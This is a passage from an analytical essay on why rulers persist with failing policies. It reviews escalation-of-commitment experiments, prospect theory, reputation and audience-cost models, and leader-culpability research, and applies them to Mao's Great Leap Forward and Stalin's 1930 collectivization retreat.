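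Later researchers narrowed the theory. Elliot Aronson argued that dissonance matters most when people's behaviour conflicts with their view of themselves as competent and decent. Others argued that people must also feel that they chose freely and are responsible for what followed. The students in Festinger's experiment could only change their minds about something they had already done, but a manager can also try to prove a decision right by spending enough to turn a failing project round. Building on the earlier work, Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976) therefore tested whether people who had chosen a failing project would put more into it than people who had inherited one.

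### Staw's experiment

His subjects were 240 business undergraduates, who played a financial executive at a fictitious company. The company's directors had set aside an extra $10 million for research and development, which had to go entirely to Consumer Products or entirely to Industrial Products. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reprints the figures subjects saw. The two divisions had very similar records. In both, sales had risen for ten years while annual earnings had fallen from about $15 million to a loss of under $1 million.

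Half the subjects made this first decision themselves, and the other half read that a predecessor had made it. The scenario then jumped ahead five years. Half of each group learned that the funded division had returned to profit while the other had sunk to a yearly loss of about $4 million, and half learned the reverse. Finally, each subject split another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion they chose. The table shows the average amount they gave the division that had received the first $10 million.

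| Who made the first decision | After bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | $13.0 million | $9.2 million |
| A predecessor | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

When the division chosen in the first decision had bad results, subjects who had made that decision gave the division over $3.5 million more than subjects who had inherited it. When the results were good, the gap was under $1 million. Self-justification predicts this pattern, since only the subjects who had made the first decision had a failure of their own to explain. But even after bad results, those subjects gave about a third of the money to the other division.

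The experiment has two weaknesses that matter for judging rulers. The first is that nobody could work out the right answer, because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, a sound decision needs an estimate of what the next dollar would earn in each division, and Staw's subjects had no basis for one. Research can take more than five years to pay off, and a division in trouble might have the most to gain from it. So the experiment shows at most that responsibility changes decisions. It doesn't show that stopping would have been better, which the definition of escalation requires.

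The other weakness is that people usually prefer the option they choose. A subject who picked Consumer Products presumably thought it the better bet. A subject who read that a predecessor had picked it may have favoured Industrial Products from the start, and would then give Consumer Products less money for that reason, even if pride played no part. Wallis and Wallis explain this objection in *Descriptive Asymmetries In Evaluative vs Non-Evaluative Framing of The Dollar Auction*. It comes from the psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who reported in 2009 that the effect of responsibility largely disappeared when they compared people who had preferred the same option.

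Research on how people interpret evidence fits either explanation. Schultze et al. (2012) found that people who had started a course of action judged information about it in a way that favoured reinvesting, and that this bias accounted for part of the effect of responsibility. The participants may have been protecting themselves or may have started with a higher opinion of the project. In both cases the bias affects their estimate of the odds of success, as it did in Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire about the plane.

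### Attempts to repeat it

Several researchers have failed to replicate Staw's result. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) tested only the condition in which he had found the most escalation, where subjects had made the first investment decision themselves and it had turned out badly. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 subjects gave the failing division 46% of the new money, compared with about 65% in Staw's experiment. The Singers also sorted people by personality. "Repressors", who tend to keep threatening thoughts out of mind, split the money roughly evenly, although they might seem the most likely to escalate.

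Armstrong and colleagues obtained the original case from Staw and changed the spending from research to advertising or product design. All 365 subjects had made the first decision themselves. Across seven comparisons, the subjects reinvested an average of 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. The researchers had expected escalation. They wondered whether people give up on advertising sooner because it is supposed to work quickly, but changing the period from five years to five quarters made no consistent difference.

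Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), stayed closer to the original. They translated Staw's text into Polish, varied both responsibility and results, and by coincidence also had 365 participants. Responsibility made no detectable difference overall (*p* = 0.83), nor did it matter more after bad results than after good ones (*p* = 0.70). Participants gave somewhat more to the division that was doing better. The article describes this as consistent with Staw, but his participants gave more, on average, to the division that was doing worse.

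The Polish study left out a step that may matter. Staw had asked those who made the first decision to write a brief justification of it, and writing down reasons may be what commits a person. Białek and colleagues omitted this step because writing also improves memory, which would have made the result harder to interpret. The omission is a fair objection to their study, but Armstrong's subjects wrote explanations in his first experiment and didn't escalate either.

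Other attempts have been more favorable to the theory. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists the results of a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed. Białek and colleagues also mention a study that found escalation among German participants but not Chinese ones. That result would make it harder to explain Mao's behavior as escalation, but such experiments are not strong enough evidence to support conclusions about him.

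*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, is the broadest summary and drew on more than 160 studies. On average, people escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, and also when they had already spent more. The number of studies gives these averages some weight, but they are probably too high because most of the studies date from a time when researchers rarely registered their plans and journals seldom published null results. Responsibility may well have a real but modest effect that depends on details of the task that nobody has yet identified.

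Self-justification is not the only thing that makes people persist. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results each contributed to escalation but that neither was necessary for it. So a ruler's persistence is not in itself a sign that he is justifying himself.

### Avoiding a loss

The main rival explanation comes from *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. They proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that to avoid a certain loss people will take risks they would not take to win more. Glen Whyte, a management scholar, applied this to escalation in 1986. He argued that after bad results, people see a choice between accepting a certain loss and risking a larger one for a chance to recover, so they take the risk and persist.

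The project from the first section shows how this works. It has already cost 100, it needs another 40, and it returns 90 if it succeeds. Someone who still counts the 100 sees stopping as a certain loss of 100, and continuing as a loss of 50 if the project works and 140 if it doesn't. Suppose that a loss hurts in proportion to its square root, so that each extra unit hurts a little less than the one before. Stopping then hurts by 10. At a 40% chance of success, continuing hurts by

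0.4 × √50 + 0.6 × √140 = 9.93

So he continues, although continuing is worth −4 by the forward-looking rule. Someone who has written off the 100 sees a gamble between gaining 50 and losing 40. If a gain pleases him as much as an equal loss hurts him, the gamble is worth 0.4 × √50 − 0.6 × √40 = −0.97 to him, and he stops.

Even with the square root, which exaggerates how quickly people become numb to losses, the first man would stop if the chance of success fell to 30%. Prospect theory is therefore better at explaining why people persist with doubtful projects than with hopeless ones. The theory needs no assumption about pride, and in experiments that Whyte published in 1993, people persisted even when someone else had made the first decision. Groups did so more often than individuals, which gives little reason to expect a politburo to restrain its chairman.

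Prospect theory has more trouble explaining the gap between Staw's two groups, since both saw the same bad results. It can do so only if people are more willing to write off a loss they inherited. That is plausible, but it means that a new ruler who quickly reverses a policy could be doing so because they don't count the earlier losses as their own, just as easily as because their pride isn't hurt.

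### Other people's sunk costs

People also seem to care about what others have spent. Białek and colleagues describe a case from Christopher Olivola's *The Interpersonal Sunk-Cost Effect* (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it. Self-justification doesn't explain this, because the eater has no decision to defend.

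Those cakes were hypothetical, but *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports an experiment in which participants had to act. They were more likely to persist with a task after a partner had worked on it, and also when they thought the partner could see their decision. The researchers take this as a challenge to the self-justification explanation and suspect that people feel a social obligation to finish what others have begun.

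Concern for an audience cannot be the whole explanation either. In three experiments with 3,888 participants, *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) found that people entrusted 29% more money to someone who had escalated than to someone who had not. If people escalated to impress such observers, they should do it more in public, but the paper found that they escalated just as readily in private.

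None of this rules out self-justification, because several motives can lead to the same decision. But it does weaken the usual inference from a successor's behavior. A successor who continues a failing policy may feel bound by his predecessor's sacrifices, or by the nation's, even if he has no mistake of his own to hide.

### Is dissonance itself sound?

Staw borrowed his theory from research on dissonance, and two recent publications have put that research in doubt.

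In the more important test, David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) ran the same induced-compliance experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries with 4,898 participants. Some participants wrote an essay against their own opinion after the experimenters stressed that they were free to refuse. Others wrote the same kind of essay without being offered a choice, and a third group freely wrote on a neutral subject. If dissonance depends on responsibility, those who freely argued against their own opinion should have moved furthest towards the position they argued for. Their attitudes did not differ significantly from those of the group given no choice. Both groups did differ from the one that wrote on a neutral subject, so arguing for a position apparently shifts people towards it whether or not they feel responsible for doing so, perhaps because they come across good arguments for it.

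This matters for Staw because he took the element of free choice from the older experiments. In a published reply, Pauer, Linne and Erb argued that the standard instructions create only an illusion of choice, and that researchers should give people actual control. They may be right, since a polite reminder that they can refuse gives participants little freedom when the experimenter is standing there with the essay paper. If that is why the experiment failed, rulers who really chose their policies might show the effect more clearly than students do, but nobody can establish that from this experiment.

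*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area woman who predicted that a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. In the book's account, the believers avoided publicity until the flood failed to arrive, then eagerly sought converts. Readers have applied the story to failed political prophecies ever since.

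Thomas Kelly examined newly unsealed papers from the study and concluded in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that its central claims were false and that Festinger and his co-authors knew it. He reports that the group sought converts well before the predicted date, and that soon after the date it gave up its beliefs and broke apart. The observers also interfered with the group. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority, and researchers invented psychic messages.

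Martin went on claiming to receive messages from other worlds for decades, under the name Sister Thedra, so she at least did not become a sceptic, but that is hardly the same as a group redoubling its efforts. The saucer group is not sound evidence that failure strengthens conviction. A better defence of Festinger's dissonance theory is that it never depended on one small sect. It has been tested in decades of laboratory experiments, which Kelly's article does not challenge. The multi-laboratory result does challenge them, however, so the two criticisms are more damaging together than either would be alone.

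### A model of the taste for consistency

Whatever the state of the experiments, a model can show what a desire to have been right would lead a person to do. Three economists, Erik Eyster, Shengwu Li and Sarah Ridout, set one out in *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021). Their decision-maker cares partly about results and partly about being able to regard all his choices, past and present, as the best he could have made. He may adopt a *rationale*, meaning a different set of preferences from some limited range, and he chooses it together with his next action. He maximises

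(1 − γ) × *U* + γ × (*V* − *V*\*)

Here *U* is his real payoff and *V* is his payoff as judged by the rationale. *V*\* is the best payoff, judged by the same rationale, that he could have had if he had known at the start what he knows now. The last bracket is zero if his choices look perfect and negative if they look mistaken. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much he cares about looking right to himself.

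Suppose a ruler has spent 100 on a project and now learns that finishing it will cost 40 and return 27 for certain. Never starting would have left him at 0. He will end at −100 if he stops and −113 if he finishes, so he should stop. But suppose he can persuade himself, perhaps by dwelling on national glory, that the finished project is worth anything up to 150.

If he finishes and values the project at 140 or more, both starting and finishing it look right, so the last bracket is zero and his total is −113 × (1 − γ). If he stops, he has to admit that he wasted 100, whichever of these valuations he holds, and his total is −100. He therefore finishes whenever γ is above 13/113, or about 12%, which represents a fairly mild wish to have been right.

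Past spending affects the ruler's choice even though it is irrelevant to the real payoff. If he had spent only 20, he would finish only if γ were above 13/33, or about 39%, because he would have a smaller mistake to explain. An heir who took over at this point would stop whatever his γ, unless he cared only about consistency. The heir never chose to start the project, so he can stop without regretting any decision of his own.

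The ruler's choice also depends on which excuses are available to him. If he can believe the project is worth at most 80, finishing still leaves him with some regret, so he finishes only if γ exceeds about 25%. He may also find an excuse for stopping. If he can tell himself that the lessons of the attempt were worth the 100 he spent, stopping looks as wise as finishing, and he stops because it costs less.

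Mao had an excuse for stopping ready at Lushan, when he said that the party had paid heavily but the people had learned a lesson. A leader who can say this can end a policy and still claim he was right about it. Self-justification therefore explains persistence only when a ruler finds it easier to justify continuing than stopping, and evidence of his pride cannot show which he found easier.

### Finding the motive in a ruler

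The obvious test is to compare the ruler who started a policy with a successor who faces the same evidence. If the first ruler persists and the successor stops, having started the policy seems to explain the difference, but the two usually differ in other ways. The successor may have privately doubted the policy for years, whereas the first ruler launched it because he believed in it. The successor can also blame his predecessor, and may even gain by doing so, while the first ruler would have to blame himself. Finally, the successor may find it easier to accept what has been lost.

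Rulers rarely pick their successors at random, so some of these differences can instead make an heir more likely to continue a failing policy. *Vicarious entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) found that people escalated someone else's failing decision when they felt a psychological connection with the person who had made it. The same may be true of heirs whom a dictator has chosen for their loyalty. *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions* (Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, 1989), based on research within a working organisation, found only conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the next. An heir's prompt reversal of a policy is therefore weak evidence that the ruler who began it was justifying himself, while an heir's decision to continue it is rather better evidence that something besides authorship was keeping it alive.

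Comparing how the same ruler treats different policies is usually more informative. Suppose he drops failing policies that he inherited or that colleagues talked him into, but clings to equally bad ones that he devised himself. His character and the general security of his position are much the same in both cases. His initial confidence in the policies may still differ, so the best cases are policies that he once strongly supported but did not originate.

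By this test, Mao is a poor example of simple self-justification. He claimed the steel target as his own more clearly than any other part of the Leap, yet he was willing to call it a catastrophe and cut production targets. He was also as responsible for the Leap in March 1959, when he was correcting it, as in August, when he was attacking its critics. Perhaps Peng's letter hurt his self-image in a way that earlier reports of failure had not. It could equally have frightened him as a political threat, and dissonance theory offers no way to distinguish these explanations after the fact.

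Private papers might show whether a ruler is protecting his self-image or his position. A ruler protecting his self-image should explain away bad news even in notes he expects nobody else to read. One protecting his position has good reason to keep an accurate account for himself while saying something else in public. Mao's notes on hidden grain can't be used for this test, because he wrote them for officials.

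Experiments on students can't substitute for evidence about rulers themselves. Staw's subjects spent imaginary money in a single exercise that had no correct answer, and the people around them had no reason to lie about the results. A dictator may have spent decades hearing that he is a genius, which could make an error harder for him to admit than for a student. It could also make him so sure of himself that he can admit one easily. The experiments don't show which is more common. They also leave out what a ruler could lose by reversing a policy, since the students could move their money to the company's other division without losing anything.

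## Working out what reversal would cost the ruler

Unlike Staw's students, a ruler who abandons a policy may lose authority, office or his freedom. That risk can lead him to continue a failing policy even if he knows it is failing and does not care about having been right.

### What an admission gives away

The leader of a communist party claims the right to rule on the grounds that he and the party understand better than anyone else where history is heading and how to get there. He cannot appeal to votes, as an elected leader can, or to ancestry, as a king can, so a serious mistake casts doubt on his right to rule as well as on his policy. He can usually admit errors of execution safely, and communist parties even had a ritual for it, self-criticism. Admitting that the whole direction was wrong is much more dangerous. This may be why Mao could call the steel drive a catastrophe at Lushan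 but insisted that the Leap was only a partial failure.

Admitting failure also helps the ruler's rivals. Officials who privately doubt a policy often do nothing because each fears being the only one to speak. When the ruler himself says that it failed, they all learn at once that the others know it too. Whoever warned against the policy gains the most, which makes critics who were right especially dangerous to the ruler.

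Colleagues who supported the policy, by contrast, could share the ruler's disgrace. Sudduth (2020) argues in *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* that members of a ruling coalition hesitate to remove a leader who took them into a war that is going badly, because they would inherit the blame. Middle- and low-ranking officers, who do the fighting and had no part in the decision, have more reason to act.

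Finally, a ruler has to consider what happens after he loses office. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who left by their country's regular procedures faced exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those removed irregularly, for example in a coup. People who seize power have good reason to make sure their predecessor cannot come back.

### The gamble for resurrection

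Even a slim chance of success can look attractive to a ruler who will probably fall if he abandons the policy. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses this gamble mathematically for foreign interventions, where the head of state is likely to know much more than the citizens about how things are going.

Suppose that stopping a policy costs the country 10 and leaves the ruler a 30% chance of keeping office. If he continues, there is a 20% chance that the policy succeeds, in which case the country loses nothing and his office is safe. Otherwise the country loses 50 and he has a 20% chance of surviving. Continuing costs the country 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, four times as much as stopping. But the ruler's chance of keeping office if he continues is

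0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%

He does better by continuing. Disaster would be five times as bad for the country as stopping, but it would lower his own chance of survival by only 10 percentage points, because he probably wouldn't survive stopping either. With these figures, he continues whenever the chance of success is above 12.5%.

Now suppose that he can purge his critics, and that this raises his chance of surviving a failure from 20% to 50%. His chance of keeping office if he continues becomes

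0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%

After the purge, he would continue even if he knew that the policy could not succeed, because he is now more likely to survive a disaster (50%) than a retreat (30%).

Most rulers presumably care about something besides office. Let keeping office be worth *V* to the ruler, in the same units as the national losses, and suppose that he counts those losses in full. Before the purge he continues only if

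0.36 × *V* − 40 > 0.30 × *V* − 10

which requires *V* to be above 500, or ten times the worst loss the country could suffer. After the purge, the 0.36 becomes 0.60 and the threshold falls to 100. Before the purge only an extraordinarily selfish ruler would gamble, but afterwards a moderately selfish one would.

| Situation | Keeps office if he stops | Keeps office if he continues | Continues if he values office above |
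|---|---|---|---|
| No purge | 30% | 36% | 500 |
| Purge protects him after a failure | 30% | 60% | 100 |
| Purge, and stopping is also made safer | 70% | 60% | No value is high enough |

The last row shows why a purge need not prolong a failing policy. A ruler may find it safe to reverse course once no critics are left to exploit the admission of failure. But adopting the position of people he has just punished suggests that they were right. He may find it easier, at least for a while, to deny the failure than to explain why he has taken their advice.

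### Making it safe to stop

In the example, the ruler stops once his chance of keeping office after a retreat exceeds 36%, or 60% if he has carried out the purge. Colleagues can also make him more willing to retreat by making the loss of office less frightening, even if his chances of keeping it stay the same.

Such an offer works better if it expires than if it is a general guarantee. Suppose the ruler values office at 100, a quiet retirement at 60 and prison at 0, cares about nothing else, and has a 30% chance of keeping office if he stops and 36% if he continues. If losing office always means prison, stopping is worth 30 to him and continuing 36. If his colleagues promise retirement only if he stops now, stopping is worth 30 + 0.7 × 60 = 72, and he stops. If they promise retirement whatever he does, stopping is still worth 72, but continuing is worth 36 + 0.64 × 60 = 74.4, so he continues,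 although the advantage of doing so has fallen from 6 to 2.4.

Evidence from wars supports the basic idea. In *Fighting for Survival*, Goemans (2000) compared democracies, dictatorships and mixed regimes, which combine features of both. Only the leaders of mixed regimes were likely both to lose power and to be exiled, imprisoned or killed whether the defeat was moderate or disastrous. They therefore had little reason to accept a moderate defeat, and the wars they were losing lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides. Goemans uses the same reasoning to explain why German and Russian leaders kept fighting the First World War after they realised they were losing. In the formal model in Debs and Goemans's *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, leaders concede more readily when losing office has milder consequences.

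In 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, the first time a foreign state had arrested a former leader for international crimes. Daniel Krcmaric treats the arrest as an event that suddenly made exile look less safe to other leaders. Before 1998, leaders responsible for atrocities were about as likely as others to go into exile. Afterwards they were less likely to, and civil conflicts lasted longer. Other things also changed in the late 1990s, so the arrest may not explain the whole difference, but the result is what one would expect if leaders feared arrest abroad. It suggests that efforts to punish such leaders can make it harder to persuade them to leave.

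The finding about mixed regimes is a reason not to assume that dictators gamble because they are dictators. A secure ruler has little reason to gamble for resurrection. If the ruler in the example had a 95% chance of surviving a retreat, continuing would help him only if his chance of surviving failure were above about 94%.

### Who can punish a dictator?

James Fearon introduced *audience costs* in a 1994 article on international crises. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down may end up worse off at home than if he had never made it. Fearon argued that this risk can be useful because it gives the other side reason to take the threat seriously. He expected democracies to have an advantage, since voters can remove a leader who bluffs. A ruler who stakes his name on a steel target runs the same risk at home but gains little from it, because a domestic campaign has no foreign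 opponent to convince.

Jessica Weeks, another political scientist, argued in 2008 that many autocrats also face audience costs, imposed by the small group of officials, officers or relatives who could remove them. Members of this group may be promoted if enough of them move against the leader together, but anyone who does so alone will probably be ruined. They can coordinate if they can talk safely and expect to keep their careers under a new leader. When Soviet leaders ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the plotters had first secured the cooperation of the secret police, and nearly all top officials kept their posts. Such talks are extremely dangerous under a ruler who personally controls the police and appointments, as Stalin did.

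Weeks tested this on 1,582 military disputes from 1946 to 1999 by looking at how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action. If a threat is credible, the target should resist less often. Allowing for factors such as military power and geography, she estimated that targets resisted about 27% of the time against democracies and about as often against single-party states. They resisted 48% of the time against *personalist* regimes, in which power rests with one man. This is decent evidence against lumping all autocracies together. It is only indirect evidence about punishment, because the data show how foreign governments behaved, and they may have had other reasons to defy personalist rulers.

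Survey experiments in China suggest that ordinary citizens can form an audience too. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe reported in 2019 that Chinese respondents disapproved more of their government's inaction in a territorial dispute if it had first explicitly threatened force. But respondents liked vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it, and approved more of restraint when the government justified it by promising future success. Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that appealing to China's peaceful identity could soften opposition to backing down. An autocrat who retreats seems to lose some public approval, but he can limit the loss by choosing his words carefully. Disapproval in a survey is also far from enough to remove him, and the people who could do so are much closer to him than the public is.

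### Leaders who own the war

If rulers weigh what they would lose by reversing a policy, those responsible for a losing policy should persist with it longer than those who inherit it. Wars are the best test of this, because their start dates are recorded and leaders sometimes change partway through.

Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader *culpable* if he was in office when the war began, or if he took over during it and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor, such as belonging to the same faction. Her data, also described in *Understanding Leader Behavior*, cover 85 wars, 291 warring states and 396 leaders. Domestic audiences punished culpable leaders who lost but not other losing leaders. In any given month, a culpable leader's odds of fighting on, rather than settling for a loss or a draw, were about twice those of other leaders. The estimate barely shrinks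 when Croco controls for the state's military strength, its form of government and the enemy's aims, but it becomes less certain.

The most relevant comparison for rulers is among leaders who took over mid-war. In that group, the ratio was about 2.7 without those adjustments and 6.6 with them. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is uncertain because the estimate changes so much. Selection could also bias the comparison, since a country that already wants peace may choose a leader with no ties to the war. Croco tested whether recent battlefield performance, or a predecessor's removal because of the war, predicted which kind of leader came next, and found no clear relationship among 96 replacements. That is reassuring, although neither measure directly shows what the people choosing the new leader wanted.

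Culpable leaders also won more often. Their persistence may sometimes have been good judgement, or they may have started wars they had good reason to expect to win. The same pattern could appear if they believed in the war more than their successors did. Croco's evidence that audiences punish culpable leaders makes fear of punishment a plausible motive, but it does not rule out conviction or pride.

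Prorok similarly found that culpable leaders in civil wars between 1980 and 2010 were less likely to end the fighting or make concessions. Croco and Weeks later qualified this in *War outcomes and leader tenure*. They found that a war's outcome affected a culpable autocrat's hold on office only if the country's institutions left him vulnerable to removal. The outcome made no clear difference for well-protected autocrats, even those who had started the war.

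### When reversal is a confession

A reversal can also hurt a ruler through what others learn from it. Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut modelled this for managers in 1989. In their model, a manager privately discovers that the project he chose is going badly. Dropping it would be best for the firm, but it would reveal to potential employers that he had chosen poorly, so he may keep it going.

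A simple example shows how large the penalty can be. Suppose that half of all rulers are sharp and half are ordinary. A sharp ruler's policies are sound 90% of the time and an ordinary ruler's 50%. Each ruler later finds out privately whether his policy is sound. If rulers reverse exactly those policies that are unsound, the chance that a ruler who reverses is sharp is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 17%

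A ruler who continues has a 64% chance of being sharp. Reversing is the right decision, but it still ruins his reputation. Observers may realise that rulers are hiding bad policies by continuing them. In the extreme case, every ruler continues, so observers learn nothing about ability from it and go back to thinking a ruler is as likely to be sharp as not. That is still much better for him than the 17% chance they would give him if he reversed, as long as they assume that any ruler who reverses has had bad news.

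In a 1996 paper, Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole considered how such behaviour changes over time. Managers who want to look like fast learners at first overreact to new information, to show that they have it. Later they underreact, because a large change would suggest that their earlier decisions were wrong. If this applies to rulers, a ruler could launch a campaign rashly and then resist changing it a year later, without any change in his character. In *Policy Gambles* (2004), Sumon Majumdar and Sharun Mukand applied similar reasoning to governments that want to be re-elected. They may keep a policy they have reason to think is failing, because changing course would reveal poor judgement and the policy might still succeed.

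These models predict that a new ruler can drop his predecessor's policy without embarrassment, since its failure is not evidence about his own ability. Self-justification theory predicts the same.

The models assume that observers think less of people who reverse. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, tested this assumption in four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults. In one, participants read about a governor deciding whether to spend $4 billion on an infrastructure project after a study found that new technology had drastically reduced demand for it. Some read that the state had already spent $36 billion and the project was 90% finished, while others read that the state had spent nothing. Participants then rated the governor's competence from 1 to 5.

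| What the state had already spent | Governor goes ahead | Governor declines |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.08 | 3.96 |
| $36 billion | 3.62 | 3.11 |

Participants rated a governor who cancelled the nearly finished project as about as incompetent as one who started it from scratch after reading the bad news. Their willingness to vote for each governor followed the same pattern. Umphres found similar results for an airline executive and, less consistently, for a man watching a dull film in a hotel room.

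In the last experiment, participants divided a real 20-cent bonus between themselves and a fictitious partner who had supposedly played the executive. When the company had already sunk money into the plane, participants gave partners who continued 26% more than partners who stopped. The replication found a difference of 20%.

In this version the partner took over only after the first investment, so stopping could not have revealed that he had chosen badly. The reputation models therefore don't explain why participants rated him lower for stopping. They seem to have thought that finishing was the competent thing to do, and some may have had sensible reasons, since the project was 90% complete. Participants who had learned about sunk costs were no less likely to favour continuing. A new ruler may thus get less credit for abandoning a predecessor's policy than the models predict.

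These findings come from American adults judging strangers whose decisions could not hurt them. Someone whose village is short of food would probably not admire a ruler for persisting with the campaign. Umphres's results apply better to distant observers, and to projects that waste a lot of money without doing visible harm.

### Can a censor make reversal cheap?

An autocrat who controls the newspapers may escape most of these costs. He can declare victory, blame local officials, or stop mentioning the policy, and no opposition party will remind people of what he said earlier. Slantchev argues that citizens who depend on the government or its opponents for information are unlikely to learn enough to threaten their leaders with punishment, and that a free press might change this. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also identifies a free press as a factor in audience costs, which it estimates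 country by country.

The objection is a good one where the public is concerned. China's government abruptly dropped its zero-COVID policy in 2022 after years of praising it. Censorship helps a ruler much less with colleagues, who sat in the meetings and read the reports. It also cannot hide a reversal from the officials who have to carry it out. A government that decides to take less grain from the villages must instruct hundreds of thousands of people, and many of them will remember who told them to take more.

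Even so, the retreat Mao ordered in the spring of 1959 did him no obvious political harm, because he was correcting his subordinates' excesses. Reversing course in July would have harmed him for some reason beyond people noticing the change.

### Mao in July 1959

Mao had little reason to fear losing office. He chaired the party and its military commission. Liu Shaoqi had replaced him as head of state in April, but Mao had wanted to give up that post. The colleagues best placed to succeed him, Liu and the premier, Zhou Enlai, sided with him against Peng. They had also helped to run the Leap. When Mao said that everyone who had agreed to the steel target should share the blame, he was reminding them that they could not easily use the Leap against him. This fits Sudduth's argument about insiders.

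Mao may still have felt less safe than he was. In June 1957 most of the Soviet party's ruling Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev. The defence minister, Georgy Zhukov, helped to save him by flying in supporters from the provinces, and Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later. If Mao had followed these events, he would have known how much could depend on a defence minister, the post Peng held in China. Mao's talk of raising another army suggests that he had thought of this. But Peng had organised nothing, and Mao remained party chairman through the famine and until his death in 1976. He could not have known in 1959 that he would keep his office, but the fact that he did suggests that even a disastrous failure did not seriously endanger it.

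Mao didn't need the Leap to succeed to stay in power, so the gamble for resurrection is a poor explanation of what he did. But if neither retreat nor failure was likely to remove him, fear of losing office also gave him no reason to stop, and lesser stakes could decide whether he continued.

By abandoning the Leap, Mao stood to lose authority over policy and standing in the communist world, even if he kept all his titles. He had launched it after attacking his economic planners for their caution, so a reversal would have strengthened them and weakened his claim to know better. The Leap was also his alternative to the Soviet model, so abandoning it would have pleased Moscow. On 18 July, four days after Peng's letter, Khrushchev disparaged communes in a speech in Poland.

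This explains the timing rather well. Before Peng's letter of 14 July, Mao could have presented a further retreat as his own correction, but afterwards the same measures would have looked like a concession to Peng. Reversal had become more politically damaging for Mao, although the news from the villages had not changed. Peng had tried to limit the damage by calling Mao's policies sound and advising against assigning personal blame.

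Mao probably made retreat harder for himself, which this account does not easily explain. If he circulated the letter, as most historians now believe, he turned a private criticism that he could have answered quietly into a test of loyalty in front of the whole leadership. A ruler who only wanted to keep retreat easy would not have shared it. Mao may have wanted to find out who agreed with Peng, or he may have been angry and confident of winning.

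Mao could have protected his authority without reviving the Leap, by dismissing Peng for disloyalty and continuing to cut targets. On 2 August he seemed to be doing both. But the plenum condemned Peng for right opportunism, a charge that covered his opinions as well as his conduct. Any official who proposed a further retreat now risked the same label, and Mao could hardly order a retreat himself without raising the question of why Peng had lost his job.

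## Examining how doctrine explains failure away

When the Lushan plenum condemned Peng for right opportunism, it also took the position that the Leap was sound and that its troubles came from doubters holding it back. Stalin had explained the failures of Soviet collective farming in much the same way in the early 1930s. *Ideological self-justification* means using a doctrine to explain a policy's failure so that the policy and its author still appear correct.

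### How failure becomes evidence of enemies

The reasoning starts from the premise that the party's line is correct. If the harvest is bad, officials must have carried out the line badly, enemies must have sabotaged it, or people must have wavered. Anyone who blames the line itself encourages the waverers and gives the enemies arguments, so he is part of the cause. Punishing him is then a way to improve the harvest as well as to enforce discipline.

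A ruler who blames a policy's failure on poor execution or resistance may be right. Governments do botch good policies, and Soviet peasants did resist the collective farms. Such blame is therefore not in itself a sign of self-justification. It becomes a problem when the ruler refuses to consider that the policy might be wrong, because he then takes each failure as further evidence that he has enemies.

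Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 50% chance that his policy is sound and unhindered, a 30% chance that it is sound but sabotaged, and a 20% chance that it is unsound. The chance of a bad harvest is 20% if the policy is sound and unhindered, and 90% otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, one bad harvest raises the chance that the policy is unsound from 20% to 33%. A second raises it to 38%.

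If his doctrine forbids him to think the policy unsound, he must divide that 20% proportionally among the other explanations, which puts the chance of sabotage at 37.5% before the harvest. One bad harvest raises it to 73%, and a second to 92%. He has calculated correctly from the evidence and is now almost certain that saboteurs are ruining a good policy.

Even the open-minded ruler can't tell sabotage from a bad policy by counting failed harvests. In this example, sabotage stays one and a half times as likely however many harvests fail, because both would produce the same figures. He needs other evidence, such as a comparison between farms that follow the policy and farms that don't.

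### Stalin's retreat of March 1930

Soviet leaders initiated the drive to merge peasant farms into collective ones. In January 1930 the party's Central Committee called for the main grain regions to be largely collectivized by the spring of 1931 at the latest, and local officials used force to meet such deadlines. On 2 March Stalin (1930), in *Dizzy with Success*, announced that half of all peasant farms had already joined, more than double the target in the five-year plan. He then complained that some comrades had let this success go to their heads. In parts of Turkestan, officials had threatened peasants with armed force and the loss of their irrigation water. Elsewhere they had begun organizing collective farms by removing the church bells. Stalin insisted that the party's policy was to let peasants join voluntarily, and that these overzealous "Leftists" were really helping right opportunism.

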